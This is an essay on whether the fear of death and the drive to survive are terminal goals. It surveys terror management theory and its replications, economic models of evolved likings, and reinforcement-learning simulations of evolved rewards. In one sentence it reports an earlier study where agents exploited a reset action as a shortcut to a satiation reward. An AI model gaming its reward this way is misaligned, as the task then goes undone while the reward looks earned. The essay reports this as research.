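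Even if Monsó is right about the minimal concept, it concerns the deaths of others. An animal might also infer that it could die as its companion did. *Mortality Awareness* (Kuylen, Han and colleagues, 2022) mentions chimpanzees that take great care when crossing roads, but a chimpanzee could learn to fear cars without thinking about its own death. Thomason and Allen report that Monsó considers it an open question whether animals understand their own mortality. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think it unlikely that an animal without language could know that it *will* die, as opposed to knowing that it can.

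They also cite an argument by the physician Ajit Varki that natural selection would have worked against knowledge of death, because the resulting fear would have stopped animals from doing what they needed to survive and breed. Humans evidently acquired the knowledge anyway, so either the fear was too weak to have that effect or people found some way to contain it.

### Terror management theory

The social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski chose the second answer. Their terror management theory, which they published in 1986, builds on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007), in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*, set out its premises:

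1. Humans, like other species, have a biological disposition towards continued life.
2. Human intelligence, which evolved because it was useful in other ways, lets people see that they will certainly die and that it could happen at any time.
3. This knowledge conflicts with the desire to live, so people are always liable to severe anxiety, even when they are in no danger.
4. Culture protects them from it. A shared view of the world offers an afterlife, or a symbolic survival through children, nations or achievements, to people who live up to its standards. Self-esteem is the sense of doing so.

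Because these beliefs depend on other people's agreement, the theory predicts that someone who has just thought about death will become fonder of those who share their values and harsher towards those who don't.

The third premise matters most for a fear of death, and researchers were slow to test it. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory* observes that hundreds of experiments had supported the theory before much work examined whether awareness of death causes anxiety. In the usual experiment, people who write about their own death do not report feeling more anxious. Landau and colleagues reply that the defences work by preventing anxiety, and they describe an experiment that supports this. Participants took a dummy pill before thinking about death. Those who believed it improved memory then defended their country against a critical essay, while those who believed it blocked anxiety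 did not.

### The judges and the replications

Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues published an early experiment in 1989 in which 22 municipal court judges in Arizona filled in personality questionnaires. Some also had to describe how the thought of their own death made them feel and what they thought would happen to them as they died. All the judges then read about a woman charged with prostitution and set her bond, the sum she would have to pay to stay free until her trial. Those who had written about death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Landau and colleagues report that in a follow-up with students, only those who morally disapproved of prostitution set a higher bond after thinking about death. The theory explains this result better than a general bad mood does.

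The difference in bond is very large for such a small group, so a larger test would be useful. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* tested whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help to design them. The established finding it chose to repeat was from a 1994 experiment, in which Americans who had written about death came to prefer an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Twenty-one labs tested about 2,200 people. Some labs used instructions that the original researchers had helped to write, and others used their own. The combined effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. An earlier meta-analysis of published experiments had put the typical effect at about 0.8.

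Three supporters of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, pointed out that the project had kept labs with fewer participants than its own plan required. When they left those labs out, the effect appeared in the labs that had followed the original researchers' advice. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*, a later paper in the same tradition, summarises their reply as a warning that the first analysis's methods could have hidden a real effect.

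Leaving out labs after seeing the results can also produce an effect by chance, so a fair analysis has to cover all the reasonable ways of choosing them. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* did this, varying which labs were included and how large an effect the analysts expected beforehand. Most versions of the analysis gave evidence against the effect.

Other replication attempts have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* tested 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, and *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failures. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results from experiments on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is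 on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but various corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis reduced it to values between −0.36 and 0.15.

A large replication supported one part of the theory, but not its account of timing. *Registered Replication Report* describes how 22 labs in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, confirmed that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind. These thoughts came more readily straight after the writing than after a delay. Landau and colleagues had described the opposite pattern, in which people first suppress thoughts of death. When they relax this effort, the thoughts return and prompt them to defend their values.

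The dispute continues. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the field dead, then a week later published a reply from a colleague, Steven Heine, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2025). I would not rely on any single experiment in this tradition, including the one with the judges. But the failed replications concern the fourth premise, that culture is a defence. People could dread death intensely and still not love their country more after writing about death. So the failures remove a supposed sign of the terror, but they do not show that people lack the terror itself.

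### The dispute over a general survival instinct

Evolutionary psychologists disputed the first premise long before the replications failed. Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos David Navarrete argued in 2006 that natural selection builds specific defences and could not have built a general survival instinct. Navarrete and Fessler had made a similar case in *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005). As Landau and colleagues restate the argument, an instinct links a limited set of cues to a response that helped ancestors reproduce. Staying alive is too broad for that, because no single response achieves it. An animal has to run from a lion, spit out bad meat and shelter from the cold, and a general urge to stay alive would not produce the right response to each.

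Navarrete and Fessler also argued that anxiety evolved because it helps animals deal with threats, so a mechanism for suppressing it seems harmful. They added that cultures often frighten people, for example with belief in hell, which is odd if the function of culture is to calm them.

*Anxiety and Intergroup Bias* (Navarrete, Kurzban and colleagues, 2004) offers a different explanation for the experiments in which reminders of death appeared to make people favour their own group. It proposes that people do this whenever they face a problem that allies would have helped their ancestors to solve, and that death is only one such problem. Landau and colleagues answer that thoughts of pain, paralysis, social exclusion or failing an exam do not have the same effect. Since the effect of death reminders is itself in doubt, it gives little support to either explanation.

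Landau and colleagues reply that this objection to a survival instinct would also rule out instincts for language, sociability and aggression, since it requires an instinct to tie a narrow cue to a fixed response. They add that Becker took the idea of a survival instinct from Darwin's picture of individuals struggling for life. Their first premise is only that living things are predisposed "in many ways" towards continued life, which is a looser claim than the word "instinct" suggests.

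The comparison with language shows that selection can produce broad abilities, but not that it produced a broad desire to survive. S.M. had no fear of snakes but still feared suffocation, which suggests that separate mechanisms are involved. The theorists have a better answer to the objection about anxiety. Fear of a lion makes a person run, whereas dread of dying some day calls for no particular action, so a mechanism that reduced only the dread would leave the useful fear intact.

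Both sides can therefore accept that evolution produced many defences, each against a particular kind of danger. They still disagree about whether a creature with those defences would be terrified of death once it understood it.

### A fear put together by thought

The human fear of death might well be a product of evolution, even if selection never favoured a fear of death as such. Someone who thinks about dying usually imagines a particular situation, such as choking, being in pain or lying alone in the dark. Each of these can arouse a fear that evolved for the real situation. Foresight extends the fear to events decades away, and because people know that death is inevitable, no escape ends the fear for good, whereas a rabbit can calm down once it reaches its burrow.

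Death would also prevent almost everything else that a person wants. A mother who hopes to see her daughter grow up has a reason to avoid dying even if she has no special fear of death. To that extent, survival is an instrumental goal for her, as it would be for any creature with long-term plans and some understanding of death.

Several observations fit this account. Toddlers cry when they are hurt or left alone, years before they understand that death is permanent. Kuylen and colleagues report that in humans and other animals, close threats engage the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain, while distant ones engage the prefrontal cortex. The thought of a remote death therefore probably starts in a different part of the brain from the fear of a charging animal. They also note that death can look like an escape to a person in great distress, so how people feel about death evidently depends on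 what they think it involves.

Kuylen and colleagues describe brain-scan experiments in which words about death, compared with other unpleasant words, reduced activity in the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, areas that help to pick out what is important. If the idea of death simply set off the older alarms, we would expect more activity there. But reading words in a scanner may have little in common with dreading one's own death.

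Selection could also have acted after people understood that they would die. If those who dreaded death more took better care of themselves and left more children, and if the difference was partly inherited, evolution would have produced a fear of death itself. Varki supposes that selection instead worked against such dread. Neither argument includes measurements of how the dread affected reproduction. The explanation that people arrive at the fear through thought is simpler, since it requires only narrower fears, foresight and ordinary desires, all of which people plainly have, but it has not been established.

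If this is right, the claim that evolution made survival a terminal goal needs correcting. Evolution instead gave the gazelle the terminal goals of escaping the cheetah, being free of pain and having air to breathe. Where gazelles evolved, an animal that pursued these goals usually stayed alive without also needing to want survival. That would explain why a harmless picture can frighten a mouse while a real lack of oxygen may not alarm a pilot.

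People can respond to dangers without these cues because they can think about survival itself. Carbon monoxide has no smell and does not set off the suffocation alarm, yet someone who learns that it is filling the room will leave. They would do so whether they want to live for its own sake or for the sake of what they plan to do tomorrow.

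## Why natural selection turns a means into an end

Animals want food, warmth and freedom from pain for their own sake. Many economists find this odd because they usually picture a rational agent as working out how to reach some final end. Since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, one might expect animals to want offspring and value everything else only as a means. But Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that people now readily give up expected offspring to consume more, and that birth rates fell as incomes rose.

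Several economists have argued that natural selection turns a means into an end because animals don't know what the means is for. An animal that likes food will usually eat when it should, without knowing how food affects its chances of reproducing.

### Why wanting only offspring works badly

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) starts from an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world. Such an agent does best by wanting only descendants. It would eat whenever eating raised its expected number of descendants, and it would never roll into a ball in front of a car. A separate liking for food, or for rolling up, could only make its choices worse.

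Animals don't understand the world well enough to work out which of their habits lead to offspring. They can't learn it from experience either, because each animal has too few offspring to learn from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, calls this a small-sample problem, and Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate it with a choice between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3, for an average of 4/3.

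Suppose an animal tries each option once, then sticks with whichever did better, or picks at random if they tied. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. They tie with probability 4/9, and half of the ties also lead to A. The animal therefore settles on A only two times in three, while an animal born with a liking for A chooses it every time.

If we ignore the offspring from the trials themselves, the experimenters average 14/9 offspring and the animals with the inborn liking average 15/9. If the two types started in equal numbers, the animals with the inborn liking would be about twice as common as the experimenters after ten generations.

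Robson compares an inborn liking to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gives to pieces and positions. Deep Blue uses these scores because it can seldom look ahead to checkmate. Its programmers could work out a bishop's value from the results of many complete games. Similarly, a taste for some food reflects how things turned out for many ancestors.

An animal with a liking of this kind can still learn. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, models an individual that chooses repeatedly between options whose outcomes it doesn't know. If its liking for each outcome matches the expected number of offspring that outcome produces, it can adapt to any such set of options with a simple rule of thumb, without estimating probabilities. Great tits coped with a similar problem in a 1978 experiment that Robson cites. They chose between two options that gave rewards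 with unknown probabilities, gave up some immediate gains to find out more, and came within 5% of the best possible total.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a liking for a food is far easier to evolve than knowledge of what the food does. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour those whose diet works out best, however complicated the chemistry. Evolving a brain that is born knowing what vitamin A is, what it does to the body and how that affects reproduction would take vastly more trial and error. An animal couldn't work this out for itself either, because it can't test how nutrients affect healthy births quickly enough for the results to be useful.

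### How strong the liking should be

Samuelson and Swinkels then calculate how strong a liking should ideally be. Their agent makes one choice, whether to accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the true gain from accepting is Δ = p − q. The agent doesn't know p or q, but it sees imperfect signs of both and uses them to form an estimate, δ, of the gain.

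Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting the option also gives it an amount y, whatever happens afterwards. This y is the built-in liking. The agent accepts when

y + δ > 0.

If y is zero, the agent cares only about success. If y is positive, it will sometimes eat even when it believes eating slightly lowers its chances of survival.

The agent accepts whenever δ is above −y. Making the liking a tiny bit stronger therefore changes only the borderline decisions, those in which δ is just below −y. If accepting would on average have helped in those cases, the stronger liking raises the agent's chance of success, and if it would have hurt, a weaker liking is better. The best y is the one at which neither change helps:

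E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0.

In words, the true gain must average zero over all the occasions when the agent's estimate is −y.

The baseline result is a special case of this formula. If the agent reads the signs correctly, the true gain averages zero whenever the estimate is zero, so the best y is zero and the agent doesn't need to like the act itself. But Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the agent must use one rule for reading every kind of sign, whether it concerns a rival, a drought or a strange fruit. Such a rule would get the borderline cases right only by coincidence.

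Now suppose that the true gain and the estimate are related by a straight line:

E{Δ | δ = t} = a + bt.

Here a is the average true gain when the agent sees nothing to choose between accepting and rejecting. The slope b measures how well its beliefs track the truth. Putting t = −y and setting the result to zero gives a − by = 0, so

y = a/b.

With a fixed at 0.2, the best liking depends entirely on b:

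| b | Best y | Estimates that make the agent reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Below −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | Below −0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | None |

In the first row, the agent's beliefs can still stop it from eating. If it estimates that eating would lower its chance of success by 0.6, it refuses, and it is right to, since the true gain in such cases averages 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. In the last row, the agent eats regardless of what it believes, because its estimate of a difference between two probabilities cannot fall below −1, and its liking of 4 outweighs that. Any liking stronger than 1 would produce the same behaviour, so the exact figure matters little. This agent is right to ignore its beliefs, since even when it feels certain that eating would ruin it, eating improves its chances by 0.15 on average.

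In this model, when individuals have poor information, natural selection gives them a drive to pursue a means even where it no longer serves its end. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People have some control over it, but they can keep their eyes open for only a few seconds before they have to blink. They are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea. The same is true of someone at a dinner party who has swallowed water the wrong way and is trying not to cough.

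Another of their examples shows where the slope comes from. Rejecting the option leads to success one time in six. Accepting it leads to success with a probability that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent's impressions of both are worthless, accepting improves its chances by an average of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, whatever those impressions are. The best liking is then at least 1, and the agent always accepts. If the agent can instead see exactly how likely accepting is to succeed, the best liking drops to 2/3, and the agent rejects the option when that probability is low enough.

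A better-informed agent sometimes needs a stronger push. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a counterexample in which the better-informed agent needs a push away from the option and the worse-informed one needs no push. The result depends on the agent's errors in borderline cases, which can differ from its errors in general. An agent that overestimates the value of eating on average can still do better with a liking for it if it underestimates that value when it is undecided.

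The theory also implies that the strength of a drive is a poor guide to how much the action matters. A liking for an action makes up for an agent's mistake about its benefits, so an agent that already understands those benefits doesn't need the liking. Samuelson and Swinkels say that people need no built-in taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

The best strength for a drive can also depend on what is in front of the agent. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but much less about whether it is safe to skip a meal, since famine can follow many good years. A very strong liking for meat would send him out on days when he should stay at home, but with a weak one he might leave a steak uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels propose a solution in which the sight of an uneaten steak makes him feel worse, which adds to the urge only when the food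 is within reach. In their numerical example, the best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the distant option and 3/8 for the one at hand, although both are equally valuable on average. They see this as an explanation of temptation. It could also explain why fear sharpens when a predator comes into view.

### Dangers that give no warning

Many people are afraid of snakes, even ones they know to be harmless, but few are afraid of mushrooms. Both can kill, and both can be good to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels attribute the difference to what a person can learn from surviving an encounter.

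They imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and travellers who survive notice nothing. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But nearly everyone who eats the mushroom learns that it is poisonous and never eats it again, so their total risk stays close to 2 in 1,000. Someone who crosses the swamp a thousand times has about a 63% chance of dying there, because every safe crossing seems to confirm that the swamp is harmless and gives them no reason to stop.

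Evolution should therefore make people most afraid of dangers that they might underestimate and that would kill them before they discovered the mistake. It should also make this fear resistant to argument, because a person who feels sure that a swamp is safe may have a good reason or may just have been lucky so far. Excessive fear can also evolve for a different reason: most of an impala's alarms are false because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Both reasons could apply to the same animal.

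### Combining ancestral and personal information

Samuelson and Swinkels treat a liking as a correction for faulty reasoning. Rayo and Robson show that even a perfect reasoner would need one if its ancestors' experience contained information that it lacked. For example, people aren't born knowing that the match between their immune system and their partner's affects the health of their children. But according to research that Rayo and Robson cite, partners with compatible immune systems tend to smell good, so people can be drawn to them without knowing why the match matters.

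The individual also has information that its ancestors couldn't have had, such as where the prey is today. Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm, and the individual to a manager who knows more than the owner about its daily running. The owner must leave decisions to the manager but can influence what the manager wants. A list of inborn responses to every possible situation would be impossibly long, and many situations are too new for selection to have acted on them.

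Rayo and Robson's simplest case has an exact solution. To make it concrete, suppose that a hiker has to decide how far to keep from a polar bear. Let x be the distance in hundreds of metres and let σ be the ideal distance, which the hiker doesn't know. The letter y now stands for fitness, not for a liking, and fitness falls with the square of the hiker's error:

y = −(x − σ)².

Ancestral experience gives one estimate, s, of the distance σ, and the hiker's own observations give another, t. Both are right on average but imprecise. The weight λ is the precision of s divided by the sum of the two precisions, where precision is one divided by variance. Someone with both estimates would choose the weighted average λs + (1 − λ)t. The hiker has only t, so a hiker who wanted only fitness would choose x = t and ignore the experience of earlier generations.

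Rayo and Robson show that the following utility function solves the problem:

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

The second term is a built-in dislike of straying from s. The hiker doesn't have to know where it comes from. Given t, expected fitness is −(x − t)² minus a constant, so the hiker makes −(x − t)² − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)² as large as possible. At the best x the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

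(1 − λ)(x − t) + λ(x − s) = 0,

and therefore x = λs + (1 − λ)t. The hiker has made the choice that combines both clues while knowing only one of them.

If λ = 0.9, s = 10 and t = 2, the dislike of straying from s counts nine times as much as fitness, and x = 9 + 0.2 = 9.2. The hiker thinks that 200 metres would be enough but feels comfortable only at 920. That distance would be 600 metres if the two clues were equally precise (λ = 0.5), and 280 metres if the hiker's own observations were much more precise (λ = 0.1).

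In this model too, poor personal information makes the drive less responsive to belief, but belief still has some effect unless λ reaches 1, where the personal clue is worthless by comparison. At λ = 0.9, the hiker's choice moves by 10 metres for every 100-metre change in the hiker's own estimate, so a large enough change could shift it any distance. The agent in the other model could start ignoring its beliefs sooner because a difference in probabilities has a lowest possible value, while distances in this model have no such limit. Whether any belief can override a drive therefore depends partly on how extreme the agent's beliefs can get.

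Rayo and Robson give the example of a trek across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers. Crossing a river is less dangerous than encountering a bear, but hikers cross so many rivers that rivers are the greater danger overall. Rayo and Robson explain the difference in worry by comparing the quality of ancestral experience with that of the hiker's own information. Hardly anyone has a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so ancestral experience of such animals is a reliable guide. People often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the particular river, which the hiker can see.

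Rayo and Robson (2013) draw the conclusion more sharply in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a later version of the paper. In their model, how strongly an individual desires a thing depends on how ignorant the individual is of its significance. They reject the common view that people want a thing in proportion to its contribution to fitness. They use the model to help explain the fall in birth rates, an example of how desires that once worked well can lead to biased choices in modern conditions.

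The ancestral information need not make an animal afraid from birth. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but in experiments described in the 2012 draft, they quickly became afraid after seeing another monkey react fearfully to one. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder. Rayo and Robson extend their model to two individuals, the second of whom sees what the first does. The more precise the ancestral information is, the more the second individual's choice responds to the first's. On this account, monkeys inherit a readiness to learn a fear of snakes from other monkeys.

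### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have tested similar ideas in simulations. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is what the program receives in its current state, and value is the total reward it can expect from that state onward. The program learns values from experience, but the rewards are fixed in advance, rather like an animal's taste for sugar.

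In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which rewards such a learner should have. They separated reward from fitness, which in their simulations was a score that the researchers kept and the program did not necessarily receive as reward. They gave the same learner many reward functions, ran it for a lifetime with each in a range of environments, and compared its average fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average. One candidate rewards exactly what counts as fitness, so the optimal function can't do worse than that one, and the experiments tested whether it does better.

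In the first experiment, a program moved around a grid of 36 squares, split by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and these corners varied from one environment to another. Fitness went up by one for each time step the program was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty program could not eat, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

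The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many of them beat every function that rewarded fitness alone. The best one gave the program a reward of −0.01 when it was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty, so thirst carried a penalty of 0.04. All the functions that did better than fitness alone penalised thirst, but only a fairly narrow range of penalties worked well. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the program drank far more than it needed to and did not eat often enough.

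The program with the best reward function treated relief from thirst as an end, although water contributed to its fitness only by letting it eat. It also learned a route between food and water, which no inborn reward could have specified because the corners where they were found changed. Such learning can turn other means into ends, but this process is separate from the search for reward functions.

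In a second experiment, food was inside boxes that the program had to open. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first half. The best reward function made opening a box more rewarding than simply being hungry, so the program spent that half opening boxes and had already learned how to get the food when it appeared. Programs rewarded only for fitness had to start learning at that point.

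Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added an experiment in which the gap was much larger. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could detect only by landing on it. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The researchers averaged the results over 200 environments:

| What the program found rewarding | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
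|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The program rewarded only for eating did worse than one rewarded for nothing. It planned as though its current sensory input were complete information about the world, so it predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. Rewarding it for unfamiliar actions kept it searching. The best reward function weighted such actions almost seven times as heavily as eating.

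Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the limits of the learners. A program with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate view of it could learn to maximise fitness from a reward for fitness alone. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar result for a fully informed agent by a different method. However, Singh and colleagues chose the features that a reward function could respond to, and they included the reward for unfamiliar actions because they expected systematic exploration to help. The experiment shows how useful such a reward is to this learner, but gives little evidence of how easily one would evolve.

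### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In those simulations, the researchers scored every reward function and picked the best one. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead let births and deaths determine which reward functions were passed on. Its simulated animals moved around an arena looking for food, and used up energy both by moving and by staying alive. Low energy and old age made an animal more likely to die, and high energy made it more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's reward function with small random changes, then learned how to behave during their lifetimes.

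The rewards started out random. Over the generations, the animals evolved a reward for eating, as expected. A small penalty for moving would also be expected, because movement uses energy, and this evolved in some cases. In others, the animals evolved a strong reward for movement, which surprised the researchers because it can make an animal too active to forage efficiently. Rewards for food with only a fifth of the normal energy were less stable than rewards for ordinary food. Selection therefore produced sensible rewards where they mattered most, but the results were less tidy than an optimal design.

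*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends the method from the appetite simulation to prey and predators. The paper argues that individuals need an innate fear of predators because they cannot learn from being killed. The simulated animals did not evolve a fear of motionless pitfalls, which injured them without killing them. This fits the argument about snakes and mushrooms, because an animal that survives a fall can learn to avoid the pit. But the pitfalls also did not hunt, and the paper takes the result to suggest that active hunting is a main source of fear. The result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

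### What the models leave out

Samuelson and Swinkels describe evolution as a designer choosing the best y, and Rayo and Robson have "mother nature" select a utility function. Both treat this as a shortcut to the long-run result of selection. Rayo and Robson say that they do not model the process. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the shortcut by noting that selection could reach their solution in small steps, each making the agent like steak a little more or a little less. That argument works when every step towards the best liking improves fitness, which their assumptions guarantee. In Kanagawa and Doya's results, some populations enjoyed movement and others disliked it, which suggests that the steps may not always improve fitness.

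The models also assume a stable environment. An inherited clue can mislead in a new environment, just as the hedgehog's habit of rolling up can fail there. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that people should now resist the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter, and Rayo and Robson say that the mechanism they describe may no longer work well because of contraception. Artificial agents have had mixed success when conditions change. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewards learned over many lifetimes kept working for other kinds of agents and in environments that behaved differently. It also describes an earlier study in which agents with a built-in reward for satiation used a reset action as a shortcut to that reward.

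Another difficulty is that the economists' agents want reproductive success as well as food. Samuelson and Swinkels give success a value of 1, and the liking for food only adjusts what the agent would have done anyway. A gazelle presumably has no beliefs about how running will affect its offspring. One could treat it as the extreme case in which beliefs about success carry no information, so that built-in likings alone determine its behavior. The model would then explain why the gazelle has such likings, but there would be no informative beliefs for its formula to balance them against.

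In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen argues more broadly that Robson overlooks useful ideas from other evolutionary research, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different in light of them. Vromen discusses specialised mental modules and quick rules of thumb. If much of behaviour comes from these, a single utility function that weighs every option may be the wrong description of what evolved.

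The economists' examples also illustrate the theory rather than test it. Nobody in these papers measures b for blinking or λ for the fear of bears, and it is easy to think of examples that fit a theory after working it out. A proper test would estimate how reliable an animal's own information was in several kinds of situation, then check whether its drives were harder to override where that information was worse. The simulations provide better evidence for the more basic claim that a limited learner can leave more offspring, or score higher on the simulation's substitute for offspring, if it wants some of the means for their own sake.

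## What would make a survival drive unconditional

A drive is unconditional only if no belief or competing gain available to its owner can outweigh it. Most terminal goals are far from unconditional. A terminal goal is one that someone wants for its own sake, which doesn't determine how much they would give up for it. A child who loves chocolate for its own sake will still trade a bar for a bicycle. Some instrumental goals come closer to being unconditional. A diabetic may want insulin only because it keeps him alive, yet hardly anything would persuade him to go without it.

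In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a built-in liking overrides every belief only when the animal's information is poor enough. To find out whether real survival drives override every belief, we have to look at what people and animals do when a drive stops being useful or something else matters more.

### Four tests of a drive

1. Does the drive persist when its function is gone?
2. Does it persist when its owner knows what the function is?
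3. Does it yield to a competing gain?
4. Does a substitute that serves the same end satisfy it?

A goal is terminal, or wanted for its own sake, only if it would persist in someone who knew that it no longer served any other purpose. A woman hurrying to catch a train will keep hurrying if nobody has told her that it isn't running, so her persistence alone doesn't make the goal terminal. She would stop if a friend offered to drive her to her destination, whereas someone walking fast for pleasure would keep walking.

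A motive's strength can be measured by how large a competing gain is needed to override it, whether the motive is terminal or instrumental. For example, either walker might stop to pick up a banknote if it were large enough.

With evolved drives, we also have to say which function we mean. An elderly widow's fear of traffic still has the immediate benefit of keeping her alive. But she will have no more children, so the fear has lost at least part of its ultimate function, which is to help her reproduce.

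### Fear and pain that outlast their function

Fear and pain continue after reproduction has ended. A neutered cat still runs from dogs. A widow past childbearing also still feels fear, though she is a less clear example because she may help to raise her grandchildren. Selection would not favour switching off fear after the last birth, because doing so would not raise R0, the expected number of offspring over a lifetime.

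Chronic pain can lose its immediate benefit as well. Pain in a broken leg makes a person rest it, but some people still hurt long after the bone has mended. *Parabrachial Calca neurons drive nociplasticity* (Condon, 2024) uses the term nociplastic pain for pain that outlasts healing or arises without injury, and attributes it to changes in the central nervous system. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, nearly 50 million people in the United States live with chronic pain. The neuroscientist Nicholas Betley says there that the problem may be a brain circuit that has become too sensitive, even when doctors can find no injury.

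The cat's fear works as it always did and only its circumstances have changed, whereas in the patient the mechanism itself may have changed. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* describes neurons in the mouse brainstem that hardly respond to heat in a healthy animal but respond strongly after inflammation or nerve damage. Chronic pain is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured a drive that never stops, though it does show that pain can continue without any check on whether it is still useful.

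### Whether knowing the function weakens the drive

People who learn why they fear death might fear it less, or might have a reason to discount the fear even if they still feel it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a course in evolutionary biology makes people less afraid of dying. The closest evidence concerns the Buddhist belief that no self persists through life. Buddhist philosophers teach that death therefore cannot destroy a self, and that people who grasp this should fear death less. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction on Americans, Hindus in India, Buddhists in Bhutan, and lay and monastic Tibetans.

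The researchers first checked that the monastics believed the doctrine that there is no lasting self. Participants rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead. Ninety-five per cent of the monastics, and none of the American Christians, also said that they used the absence of a lasting self to cope with the prospect of death.

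Yet the monastics feared death more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a little extra life so that someone else could live longer. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports that they scored especially high on fear of the self's annihilation, which the doctrine should remove. The researchers suggest that fear of death may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.

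That is a plausible reading, but comparing groups cannot establish it. Monks may think about death more than other people, or may have been more afraid of it before they joined. These monastics were also still in training, and Buddhists do not expect agreeing with a doctrine to have the same effect as years of meditation. The study does show that people can sincerely deny that there is a self to lose and still be very afraid of losing it. An evolutionary explanation challenges the fear less, since it doesn't deny that there is anything to lose.

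Epicurus similarly hoped that argument could remove the fear of death. He reasoned that it is rational to fear only what can harm you, that only bad experiences can harm you, and that the dead have no experiences. In *Does my death harm me?* (Oxford University Press), Pettigrew expects that this argument has not moved the reader, and rejects the first two premises. People can reasonably fear a war that will hurt their nieces and nephews after they are dead, and a neighbour who spoils your view harms you without making you suffer. Death may likewise harm people by taking away good things they would have had. Pettigrew thinks this justifies sadness or disappointment, but not the terror that some people feel, which must come from somewhere else. If it comes from older alarms against choking, pain and isolation, that would help explain why an argument about harm leaves it in place.

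Knowing a drive's function can still be useful. Someone who knows that most alarms are false has a reason to look behind the bush before running. Someone afraid of a harmless snake can decide to pick it up anyway, and might become less afraid by doing so. Both override a fear to get something they want, such as a safe and comfortable life, without changing their wish to go on living.

It is harder to say whether evolution gives anyone a reason to discount that wish. Selection would have made people think their own deaths were bad whether or not this was true, so the belief's popularity is poor evidence for it. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that it assumes objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. A woman who simply wants to see next spring has made no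 claim about objective value, so there is nothing to debunk. Kahane also argues that the reasoning is hard to limit to one belief. If it discredits the belief that death is bad, it also threatens our other beliefs about value, presumably including the belief that suffering matters, so it gives no reason to single out the fear of death.

The wish to live evolved as a means to having children, but that doesn't make it a mistake. A mother's love for her son evolved the same way, and reading about inclusive fitness would give her no reason to love him less.

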